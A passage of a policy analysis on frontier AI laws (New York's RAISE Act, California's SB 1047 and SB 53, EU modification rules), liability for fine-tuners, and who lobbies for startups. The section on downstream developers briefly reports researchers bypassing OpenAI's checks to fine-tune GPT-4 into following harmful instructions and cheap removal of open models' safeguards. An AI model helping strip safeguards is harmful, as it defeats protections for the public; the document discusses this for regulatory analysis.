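New York's bill did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite had objected that SB 1047 had no research exemption. New York's bill met part of that objection, but it did nothing for the charities and coalitions of researchers he had also mentioned. A university that sold access to its model might have lost the exemption for that part of its work. The exemption and its limits made little practical difference in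 2025, when even Apertus was far below the thresholds.

### Whether "every startup will eventually be covered"

The American Innovators Network asked New Yorkers to press Hochul to veto the bill. Its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, lists "myths" and "facts" about it. One of these "facts" is that the $100 million in training costs accumulates over a company's entire life and includes all its research, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". Bores maintained that only the final training runs of frontier models counted.

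Bores was right, because the bill defined compute cost as the cost of "compute used in the final training run of a model", at average published cloud prices. That excluded failed runs, experiments and researchers' salaries. The bill didn't define "final training run", which left some doubt about models trained in several stages, but any dispute over the phrase would have been about whether to leave out further costs.

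The network was right that the total had no time limit. A company would have added up its spending from the day it was founded. But only spending on frontier models counted, and a model trained from scratch was a frontier model only if its own final run cost more than $100 million. A startup that spent $10 million on a new model every year for 50 years would have spent $500 million on computing, and none of it would have counted. A company that trained one frontier model from scratch would have passed $100 million with that model alone, so the lifetime total would never have determined whether the bill covered a company that trained all its models from scratch.

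The claim about research had some basis in the original bill. The 27 March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted "compute used in training a model" and did not mention the final run. A cautious founder could have taken that phrase to include experiments, but not salaries, and only for a frontier model. Legislators had fixed the wording by the time the bill reached Hochul.

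The campaign page also warned that companies might need "external review". That probably came from the March version too, which required yearly independent audits that the June text no longer included. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same mistake in July, when it wrote that the RAISE Act's audits were arguably its most significant difference from SB 53.

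The network also argued that more organisations would reach the threshold as training became more efficient. But when training gets cheaper, models fall below a threshold set in dollars, as they would have under SB 1047. The network could have pointed out instead that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not adjust its threshold for inflation. At 3% inflation, though, $100 million would take more than 23 years to lose half its value.

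The network asked for a veto, although a clearer definition would have answered its complaint. Bores told Transformer that he had shown drafts of the bill to the leading AI companies long before its introduction, and that "venture capital groups in California" had chosen not to propose edits. Wiener had said much the same about a16z and Y Combinator the year before. A veto would have saved money for companies with frontier models, but a startup with a $10 million model would have gained nothing, because the bill imposed no requirements on it.

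### Whom the distillation clause could have reached

The campaign page's complaint about the $5 million figure for distilled models was more plausible, since many startups could spend that much. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, somewhat fewer than Apertus took to train.

Under the June text, a startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model into a smaller one with similar abilities would have produced a frontier model. But the bill would have given the startup no duties until it became a large developer by spending more than $100 million on frontier models, which would have taken 17 such projects. The network's page mentioned the $5 million threshold but left out the $100 million one.

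The clause applied mostly to the large laboratories, which distil their biggest models into cheaper versions that many of their customers use. Without it, a company could have followed the bill for the original model and then released a nearly equivalent small version that the bill did not cover. For a company that was already a large developer, every distilled model costing more than $5 million would have needed the same tests and safeguards as the original.

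The clause could also have covered a company that distilled on a large scale without training a frontier model from scratch. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and DeepSeek put the rental cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, just above the clause's minimum. Even if V3 had met the bill's definition of a distilled frontier model, DeepSeek would have had to train 18 models at that cost to count as a large developer.

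The campaign page didn't mention that a small company could become a large developer by buying all the rights to a frontier model from another developer. The buyer took over the seller's duties, regardless of how much the buyer had spent on computing. A startup that bought a model cheaply from a failing laboratory would have become subject to the protocol and incident-reporting requirements, and to fines for violating them.

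### Jack Clark's warning about smaller companies

Anthropic says more about catastrophic risk than almost any other large developer, and it had helped SB 1047 in the bill's final weeks. But its co-founder Jack Clark used the small-developer argument against the RAISE Act. In a list of concerns posted online soon after the legislature passed the bill, he wrote that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". He also found some definitions too broad and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents too short, and he worried that the state might punish a company without first giving it a chance to correct a fault.

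Bores replied that "an army of lobbyists" was portraying the bill as a burden for startups, and that Clark's language "perpetuates that falsehood". He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on the final training runs of frontier models. He also called it scaremongering to suggest that courts would impose the largest fines for minor infractions.

Bores was right about ordinary startups. Nobody could become a large developer without spending more than $100 million on computing, except by buying a frontier model outright. He and Clark were each partly right about the fines. The $10 million maximum applied to any violation, including a failure to keep a record, so Clark was right that a minor fault could in principle bring a very large fine. But the bill also required the size of a fine to depend on how severe the violation was.

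Clark could have made a stronger argument about fines if "smaller" meant smaller than Google. The March version had capped fines at a share of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The June text switched to fixed amounts. The maximum for a first violation rose from $5 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $100 million, and fell from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion. The switch raised the maximum for large developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more.

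Returning to percentages would have fixed this. Clark's other requests, for narrower definitions, more time and a chance to correct mistakes, would have helped every large developer, including Anthropic. A company subject to the law could reasonably ask for these changes without citing smaller companies as the reason.

### The 2026 amendment

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". According to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that legislators introduced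 the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment replaced nearly the whole bill with a close copy of SB 53. The table compares the June text with the amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | June 2025 | March 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
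| Who has the heavier duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Laboratories with very large models and little revenue |
| Other developers above 10^26 operations | No duties | A short report for each model, incident reports within 72 hours and no false statements about catastrophic risk | The public |
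| Minimum cost of a frontier model | $100 million | None | The public |
| Models distilled for over $5 million | Frontier models | No special rule | Mainly large laboratories |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban | Large developers |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only | Large developers |
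| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs | None | Required of large frontier developers | The public |
| Academic exemption | Accredited colleges and universities | Only those in New York, and the state's Empire AI computing consortium | New York's universities, relative to others |

Only the revenue threshold gave small companies much relief, and the ones it helps are unusual in having little revenue but enough money to train a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, would have had to write a full safety protocol under the June text of the RAISE Act if it trained such a model. Under the amended law it would publish the same short report as in California. The exemption is sensible for a company short of staff but harder to defend for one with billions of dollars in the bank, because its models could be as dangerous as those of a company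 with paying customers.

Small developers lost a possible exemption when the amended law dropped the minimum training cost. The June text would have left out anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the amended law gives them the lighter duties. The change has had no practical effect so far, because chip rents have stayed too high for anyone to train at that scale below that cost. But falling chip prices can now bring new companies under New York's law, as opponents of fixed compute thresholds had feared.

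Removing the distillation clause made little difference to startups, which had been far below the $100 million total that the old bill required. A large laboratory no longer has to treat a small model as a frontier model just because it was distilled from one.

The tenfold cut in fines helped only large companies, although Clark had presented the fines as a danger to smaller ones. A developer with $500 million or less in revenue faces no fine under the main penalty provision, so a lower maximum does not help it. For a company just above that threshold, the new maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Google it is negligible. The legislature could have exempted every company below $500 million and kept the $10 million fine for the rest.

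One model card can now satisfy both states because New York's law matches California's more closely. This helps any company that has to follow both laws, and proportionally a small laboratory most. Some differences remain. A frontier developer has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's academic exemption would cover Columbia but not Stanford.

New York also left more for regulators to decide. The new office that will run the law may add reporting or publication requirements by rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A laboratory with a very large model and little revenue can work out what it must file in January 2027, but the list may be longer a few years later.

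## 2025 and 2026: fine-tuners, open-weight developers and the reach of liability

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act imposes duties on a startup that cheaply adapts someone else's model. But such laws can still affect the startup by changing what the model's developer is willing to publish or permit. The startup also faces legal risks directly, because negligence and product liability law have no compute threshold.

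### Why regulators might want to reach modifiers

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford think it sensible to start with rules for the companies that build the underlying models. But they worry that a downstream developer can undo what those rules achieve.

One way to do this is to remove a model's safeguards, which is cheap with open models and, in experiments the paper describes, left most of their abilities intact. Researchers also got past OpenAI's checks and used the company's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 until it acted on harmful instructions. Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safety training of both open and closed models. A startup that teaches a model to answer insurance questions may make it less safe without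 knowing.

Modifiers can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues rely on earlier work by Davidson and others, who measured each improvement by the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques Davidson's group studied, such as teaching a model to use a search engine, had the same effect as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would score like one trained with 2 × 10^26, but its total under a law that counts only operations would barely rise.

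There is much less evidence of actual harm. The paper describes verifiable examples as "surprisingly scarce" and gives deepfakes as a plausible case, but it does not establish whether their makers used modified models.

A government could require modifiers themselves to register, update the model's documentation, test it again and report incidents. A regulator could then act against whoever made a dangerous change. But there are many modifiers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently versions of other models, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues expect that high compliance costs would keep some small firms out of the market, while others would ignore the law because they couldn't afford to follow it or didn't expect anyone to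 check. A fine-tuner may also know too little about the model's original training to find a fault that fine-tuning has introduced.

The alternative is to make the original developer guard against modification. It could vet its customers, monitor their fine-tuning, cap the computing power they use or forbid certain changes in its licence. The law then wouldn't apply to startups, but the original developer would have more control over them. The paper warns that a cautious developer might ban modification altogether, and that many of these measures wouldn't work for open models, which the original developer no longer controls.

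An exemption may not always be the least burdensome option for startups, though people who speak for them tend to assume it is. A startup might prefer to register with a regulator rather than let its supplier inspect its training data, especially if the supplier sells a competing product.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and want any law on original developers to make them consider how others could modify their models. They would hold direct duties for modifiers in reserve. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might now be unacceptable. One such reason would be heavy use of computing power, perhaps starting at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the law. The modifier would have to register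 and show that the added risk was small or under control.

The safeguards test has no minimum size, so it would apply to a hobbyist who strips out a model's refusals for a few dollars. That fits the evidence on where the risk comes from. It would also put many harmless people on a government register, while anyone planning an attack would not sign up. The paper suggests a possible exemption that would help by sparing modifiers if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without its safeguards.

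### One fine-tune under five texts

A startup might download an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the largest Llama 3.1, and fine-tune it with 10^21 more. At $2 an hour for an H100, the fine-tuning costs about $1,400 and adds 0.0025% to the original training compute. None of the five texts in the table gives the startup any duties. The last two columns show how large the fine-tune would have to be to change that.

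| Text | Startup covered? | Fine-tune at which the answer changes | Cost of that fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | No | More than 10^26 operations, or possibly 6 × 10^25 | $140 million, or $83 million |
| SB 1047, final version | No | The same | The same |
| SB 53 | No | More than 10^26 | $140 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No | More than 10^26, or possibly 7.2 × 10^25 | $140 million, or $100 million |
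| EU guidelines, July 2025 | No | More than 1.3 × 10^25 | $19 million |

The special rule for fine-tuning in the final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model, and the startup's base model is too small to be one. To fall under the bill, the startup would have had to train a covered model itself, and it would clearly have done so if it used more than 10^26 operations of its own. The bill did not settle whether a court should add the base model's original 4 × 10^25 operations to the startup's further training. If a court did, the startup would have crossed the 10^26 threshold with more than 6 × 10^25 operations of its own.

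The result is the same under the July version. Orrick (2024), a law firm, told clients that month that the bill was "unlikely to impact most businesses" developing or using AI, but advised them to watch for changes to the thresholds. Even if the base model had been covered, the startup's fine-tune would have had to be 30,000 times larger for the startup to have duties, despite what a16z wrote in August about people who modify a model "in any way".

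Under SB 53, neither the startup nor a hobbyist who spends $2 fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law adds up the computing used for the original training and later modifications. But the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires that a frontier developer itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing on the model to meet the threshold, which neither the startup nor the hobbyist has done.

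This condition leaves a gap. If another company fine-tuned the example's base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, the result would be a frontier model, but apparently it would have no frontier developer, because neither company would have used more than 10^26 operations itself. Using this gap would cost over $80 million, so it wouldn't help a small developer.

The newsletter post *More on SB 53* criticized the bill for not making clear who must publish a report when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies a frontier model. Under the signed law, a frontier developer that deploys the modified version must publish the report, so a startup below the threshold does not have to. The original developer's duties are less clear if a modified copy is involved in a serious incident. New York's governor addressed this when she signed the RAISE Act. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's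 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to explain in its report what it does not know about a model modified by an outsider. This removes one small reason not to publish a model's parameters.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that the state is reviewing SB 53's definitions, with recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Fine-tuners have more to fear from a change to the condition about a developer's own computing than from a lower threshold. The startup in the example would still be exempt if the legislature cut the threshold to 10^25, but dropping the condition could make anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer.

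The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 had no rule for fine-tuning, and its distillation clause applied only to models distilled from a frontier model, which the base model was not. The act counted the cost of the final training run. If a court had counted the original operations but only the startup's own spending, the fine-tuned model would have become a frontier model when that spending passed $100 million, at about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act follows California's approach to defining a frontier model. The fine-tuned model is below California's threshold too.

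### Europe's one-third rule

Europe's threshold is the lowest of the five. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or 13,000 times what the startup used. The Commission calls the fraction an indicative criterion, so it could treat an unusual case differently. Williams and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had already indicated that it expected very few downstream developers to have duties.

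If a startup cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used, and the base model is in the systemic-risk class, the guidelines lower the limit to a third of 10^25 operations. That much computing, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, costs about $4.6 million. Users of an open-weight model therefore benefit when the developer publishes its training compute.

Because the limit is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it is much lower for small models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A third of that costs roughly $330,000. Plenty of startups could spend that much teaching a small model a new language or a specialist field, so this is the only case in the comparison where the rule could reach an ordinary startup.

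Its duties would then be fairly modest, because the AI Act's ordinary requirements on documentation, copyright and training data would apply only to the modification. Someone who passed the one-third limit with a systemic-risk model would also take on the heavier duties, but only after spending millions.

The rule also fails to cover some risky modifications. It doesn't apply to someone who spends a few dollars removing the safeguards from a very powerful model, and the more computing power went into a model, the more someone can modify it before the rule applies.

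Researchers have proposed stricter limits. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They suggested that American regulators count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute when it exceeds 15% of the original, which in the example would be 6 × 10^24 operations, or about $8 million. Applying the 10% figure from Williams and colleagues to Europe's threshold gives a lower limit of 10^24 operations, or $1.4 million, which is still far above the $1,400 job.

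### What an open-weight developer risks

The startup in the example may be exempt everywhere and still lose access to its base model if the model's publisher withdraws it for fear of liability. Of the American texts, SB 1047 gave the publisher the most reason for that fear, because it extended a developer's duties to derivatives that other people made from its model.

The August 2024 amendments reduced the original developer's exposure to liability. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gives the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the final text supports this account.

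The same amendments seem to have introduced a drafting error. The final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $2.50 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, though this was the case that worried open-weight developers most. The drafters almost certainly did not mean to exclude it, since the bill also required developers to assess what later modifications might do. Meta's lawyers could not have relied on the error, because a court might still have blamed Meta for releasing the original model.

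SB 53 mostly avoids the problem. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law calls for developers to identify and reduce catastrophic risks but "does not impose downstream liability". A large company must follow its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to write one that allows open release, but the law does not make it liable for someone else's fine-tune.

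Nine opponents of New York's RAISE Act, including the Chamber of Progress, Engine and NetChoice, nevertheless argued that it would hold developers responsible when other people misused applications built on their models. Their letter, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, also objected that the bill's audits would fall hardest on "upstart model developers". Legislators had dropped the audits by June 2025. Under the text they passed, a third party's misuse counted against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable and reasonable measures could have prevented it.

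The signatories also complained that the bill exempted Empire AI, New York's computing consortium for universities, and asked why any models should be exempt if they are so dangerous. That is a reasonable debating point, but an odd one for a group that says it is worried about developers without large compliance departments, since academics would have benefited from the exemption. The signatories opposed the whole bill rather than asking for a wider exemption.

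This letter gives no example of a model that a developer withheld because of a frontier AI rule. Neither do Williams and colleagues, although they discuss at length how rules could stifle downstream work. There has been little time for such a case to arise, because SB 1047 never took effect, SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act starts in 2027.

The best-known case of open models being withheld mainly concerned data protection law rather than frontier AI rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there, and the dispute was largely over whether it could train on Europeans' posts. The terms for Llama 3.2, published that September, denied the rights to those models to people and companies based in the EU,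 although Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. The larger model was probably below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold as well, since Meta had built it on a version of Llama 3.1 that took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

A startup in Lyon still lost access to a free model. The case shows that large developers do sometimes withhold models over regulation, as critics say they will. But it provides little evidence about whether a duty to test and report would have that effect, and far less about a duty that applies only above 10^26 operations.

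Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The model stayed below the level that OpenAI's own policy treats as high risk, and the company went ahead with the release. Critics of SB 1047 had doubted that a developer could test for what strangers might do to its model. OpenAI couldn't test every change, but it could try the worst ones it could think of. That is roughly what reasonable care requires, and a company of OpenAI's size can afford it, though a university with a frontier model might struggle to.

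### Contracts and ordinary negligence

Suppliers already pass legal risk down to startups without a frontier AI rule. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to indemnify Meta, which means a startup must pay if a third party sues Meta over the startup's use or distribution of the model. The requirement applies to users of any size, including the hobbyist with the $2 fine-tune.

A frontier rule could lead suppliers to add more terms to their licences and contracts. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers list forbidden modifications in their licences, and they mention contracts that would make a downstream developer pay the original developer's fines. A startup exempt from the law could then be bound by contract to pay a fine imposed under it. The risk is small under SB 53, which mostly fines large developers for their own failures to publish, report or follow their frameworks.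 It would be serious under a law that fined original developers for what downstream developers did. Legislators could protect small firms by making such clauses unenforceable against them, a much smaller change than dropping the whole rule.

Negligence law applies to the startup whatever its contracts say. Someone who suffers harm has to show that the startup owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a person should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

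Suppose the startup turns its model into an app that gives advice about medicines, and that testing for dangerous answers would cost $20,000. If skipping the tests creates a 1 in 500 chance of causing $20 million in injuries, then *PL*, the expected harm, is $40,000. That is more than the tests cost, so the startup should test. Courts treat the formula as a guide and rarely have such exact figures, but it shows why being small is a poor defence. The tests cost about the same for a firm of any size, and the expected harm depends on how many people use the app and for what.

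A specialist fine-tuner may find it harder to plead ignorance than the original developer. Meta can't foresee every use of Llama, but a company that sells advice about medicines can foresee wrong doses. Claims are difficult to prove because outsiders can rarely see how a model works or show which company's training caused a bad answer. Williams and colleagues doubt that courts will adapt quickly.

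A startup with $1 million in the bank can't pay for $20 million of injuries, so the victims' lawyers will look for a richer defendant, most obviously the company that trained the original model. This gives Meta a real reason for concern. Even if the startup has agreed to indemnify that company, it can't pay more than it has. A law that exempts small developers from liability therefore leaves the cost with the victims or moves it to the model's supplier, which may respond by publishing less.

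Since January 2026, under California's AB 316, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation or blame someone else. But it expressly covers those who modify a system, and it has no exemption for small defendants.

### Strict liability in Europe, and a proposal in Congress

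The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. These rules remove much of the protection that a system's complexity gives its developer in a negligence case.

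The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Only individuals can claim. The risk of a claim is therefore low for a startup whose fine-tuned model helps insurers sort their paperwork, and much higher for one that sells a health app to the public.

Liability does not depend on the number of training operations. The startup that sells the app is its manufacturer, even if it spent $1,400 on fine-tuning or nothing at all. A company that modifies a model and only passes it on can also count as a manufacturer if the modification is substantial, which broadly means that it changes the model's performance or purpose in a way the original maker did not foresee and increases the danger. The company can defend itself by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product it did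 not affect. This defence works well for a rebuilt car but poorly for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change parameters throughout the model and nobody can point to the part that gave the wrong dose.

Hobbyists are better off because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model for anyone to use is exempt. If a startup then builds the student's model into a paid product and the model harms a customer, the customer can sue the startup but not the student.

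It is less certain that the exemption protects the big open-weight developers. Llama's licence restricts what users may do, so it may not count as free and open-source software, and a company that gives a model away to support its business may be acting commercially. Courts will have to decide. If Meta is exempt, a startup that sells a product built on Llama must answer an injured customer's claim without Meta. If Meta isn't exempt, the customer can claim the full amount from either company, but this helps the startup little because Meta could still use its licence to try to recover the money from the startup. The directive stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but it leaves them fairly free to divide the cost among themselves.

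Under one provision, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree in advance not to claim compensation back from that firm. This helps a startup that supplies a larger company, but not one that depends on a larger company's model.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would take the United States in a similar direction by letting people sue the developers of AI systems for defective design or failure to warn. A company that substantially modified someone else's system could be sued as a developer. The bill has no threshold for compute, cost or revenue, so it would apply to the startup in the example. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with business customers, which could improve the terms a startup gets from its supplier.

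Some opponents of frontier rules prefer liability law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March, told the two companies to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline developers. A careful startup might agree, because liability costs little until somebody gets hurt, whereas every firm covered by a reporting law must pay to comply. But product liability applies to the startup, which an approval process for the most advanced models would not have covered.

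## 2025 and 2026: who funds and speaks for Little Tech

Few startups can afford a lobbyist, so others usually make their case. In the fights over SB 53 and the RAISE Act, their advocates were mostly the venture firm a16z, a lobbying group it helped to found, and two older organisations that Google has supported. In August 2025 investors and technology executives also formed a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

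### a16z and the American Innovators Network

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined Little Tech as technology startups, in contrast to Big Tech, and wrote that the political efforts of their firm, a16z, were "entirely focused on defending Little Tech". The firm's proposals for Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, argue that without competition from startups, large companies would control the market and consumers would get worse products.

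The firm's policy staff also write legal arguments. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional because they burden trade between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork, partly because farmers could produce pork separately for California or stop selling there. A developer who publishes an open model has no such choice, because they can't stop people in New York from downloading it.

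Perault and Ramaswamy write that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply with the state proposals. This overlooks the $100 million threshold in the RAISE Act, one of their main examples. They also cite a study that found Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%, but that law, unlike the RAISE Act, applied to ordinary small companies.

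In April 2025, a16z and Y Combinator launched the American Innovators Network with the companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator said that "six or so huge companies" should not dictate policy. The network's first director, Vanessa Day, had been a vice president at the political consultancy Targeted Victory, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025).

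A year later the American Innovators Network (2026) listed 31 partners, including a16z itself and Speedrun, a16z's programme for very young startups. Many of the others are small, but the list also includes Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake for about $14 billion. None of the partners is known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

One of the smaller partners, Slingshot AI, makes a mental health app. Its general counsel, John Hsu, said that decisions in Congress and the states would determine whether companies like his could grow. He has good reason to watch state laws on AI therapy, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes any duties on his company.

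In New York the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, Transformer found. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, and these advertisements appeared more than six million times. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying in the state on similar bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The network spoke to legislators about startups, although the RAISE Act's duties fell on large developers.

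### What a16z owns

*The Power Brokers*, published in a16z's newsletter, counts the firm as an investor in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies, including OpenAI, xAI, SpaceX, Stripe and Safe Superintelligence. Its portfolio companies make up 44% of the combined value of all AI startups worth at least $1 billion. That figure counts each company's full value, not just a16z's share, so a few giants such as OpenAI must account for most of it.

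The firm also makes a great deal of money from younger companies. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in deals that The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* values at over $8 billion for a16z. An investor with returns like these needs no hidden motive to want startups to do well. (Both buyers are a16z companies too, so the line between Little Tech and its larger rivals runs through the middle of the portfolio.)

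For most AI laws, a16z's interests and those of its small companies probably coincide. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, examined 18 of the firm's investments, including companion apps, a tool for cheating in job interviews and a platform that hosts models for making deepfakes. The group picked them because they were notorious, so they don't represent the whole portfolio, but they show that some of a16z's smaller companies have a lot to lose from laws on child safety, deepfakes or consumer protection.

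Frontier AI rules affect a different part of a16z's portfolio. OpenAI and xAI are among the few companies that train models large enough to be covered, while Cursor or a companion app can be worth billions without ever training one. So when a16z opposes a frontier AI rule, most of its companies that the rule would directly affect are large. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that Marc Andreessen's years on Meta's board make the Little Tech agenda unconvincing.

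Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify because it is small but worth $32 billion. It was the company most likely to benefit from New York's switch to a revenue threshold. After Governor Hochul signed the act, Day thanked her in the American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech". The thanks were deserved if Little Tech includes Safe Superintelligence, but most founders had no duties for the amendments to remove.

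a16z's portfolio gives it a financial interest in both the small companies it talks about and the large ones it mentions less. Its partners may still sincerely believe that any rule on models will eventually spread to startups, and they said much the same before they owned some of these stakes.

### Engine and the Chamber of Progress

Engine began in 2011 and has a longer record than the American Innovators Network. Its two nonprofit arms received $4.4 million between 2013 and 2015, The Intercept reported. Google was one of the donors, but neither Google nor Engine disclosed how much it gave. Apple, Facebook and the Koch and Knight foundations also contributed. Yelp, one of Google's fiercest critics, was a member. Luther Lowe, Yelp's policy chief at the time, later moved to Y Combinator.

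In 2017 Engine's director testified in the Senate against a bill that made websites liable for helping sex traffickers. Google opposed the bill too but stayed in the background, and its lobbyist cited Engine's statements in messages to congressional staff. Rick Lane, a lobbyist on the other side, told The Intercept that warning that a bill will hurt Google and Amazon is "not going to get you far", but that warning about harm to startups can be effective.

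Engine replied that it takes its positions from startups and had disagreed with Google before, most visibly in 2014, when it backed strict net neutrality rules and Google was more muted. The Campaign for Accountability, which made the accusations, itself received major funding from Oracle, which was suing Google. Oracle denied any part in the report.

Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a staff of six, a foundation grant for work with founders from underrepresented groups, and a weekly profile of a startup. It also describes joint research with the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. Engine's regular contact with founders makes it a better guide to their concerns than a campaign website. On frontier models, Engine has mostly made the indirect argument, as in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026),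 that rules for the largest models still affect startups that build on them. That could be true regardless of who funds Engine.

The Chamber of Progress presents itself as an industry coalition, not as a voice for startups. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of Google's public policy team, founded it in 2020, and its partners have included Google, Amazon and Facebook, according to InfluenceWatch. The group says in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* that partners have no vote or veto over its positions. A partner that dislikes a position can still stop paying, so the rule offers less independence than it seems to. The Chamber warned that SB 1047 and SB 53 would burden startups, but most of the duties would have applied to a few companies, including its largest partners.

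### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The super PAC, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million in commitments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push*, names its leaders as Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Zac Moffatt, who runs the consultancy Targeted Victory. Day had worked for Targeted Victory, but that doesn't show that the two groups coordinated.

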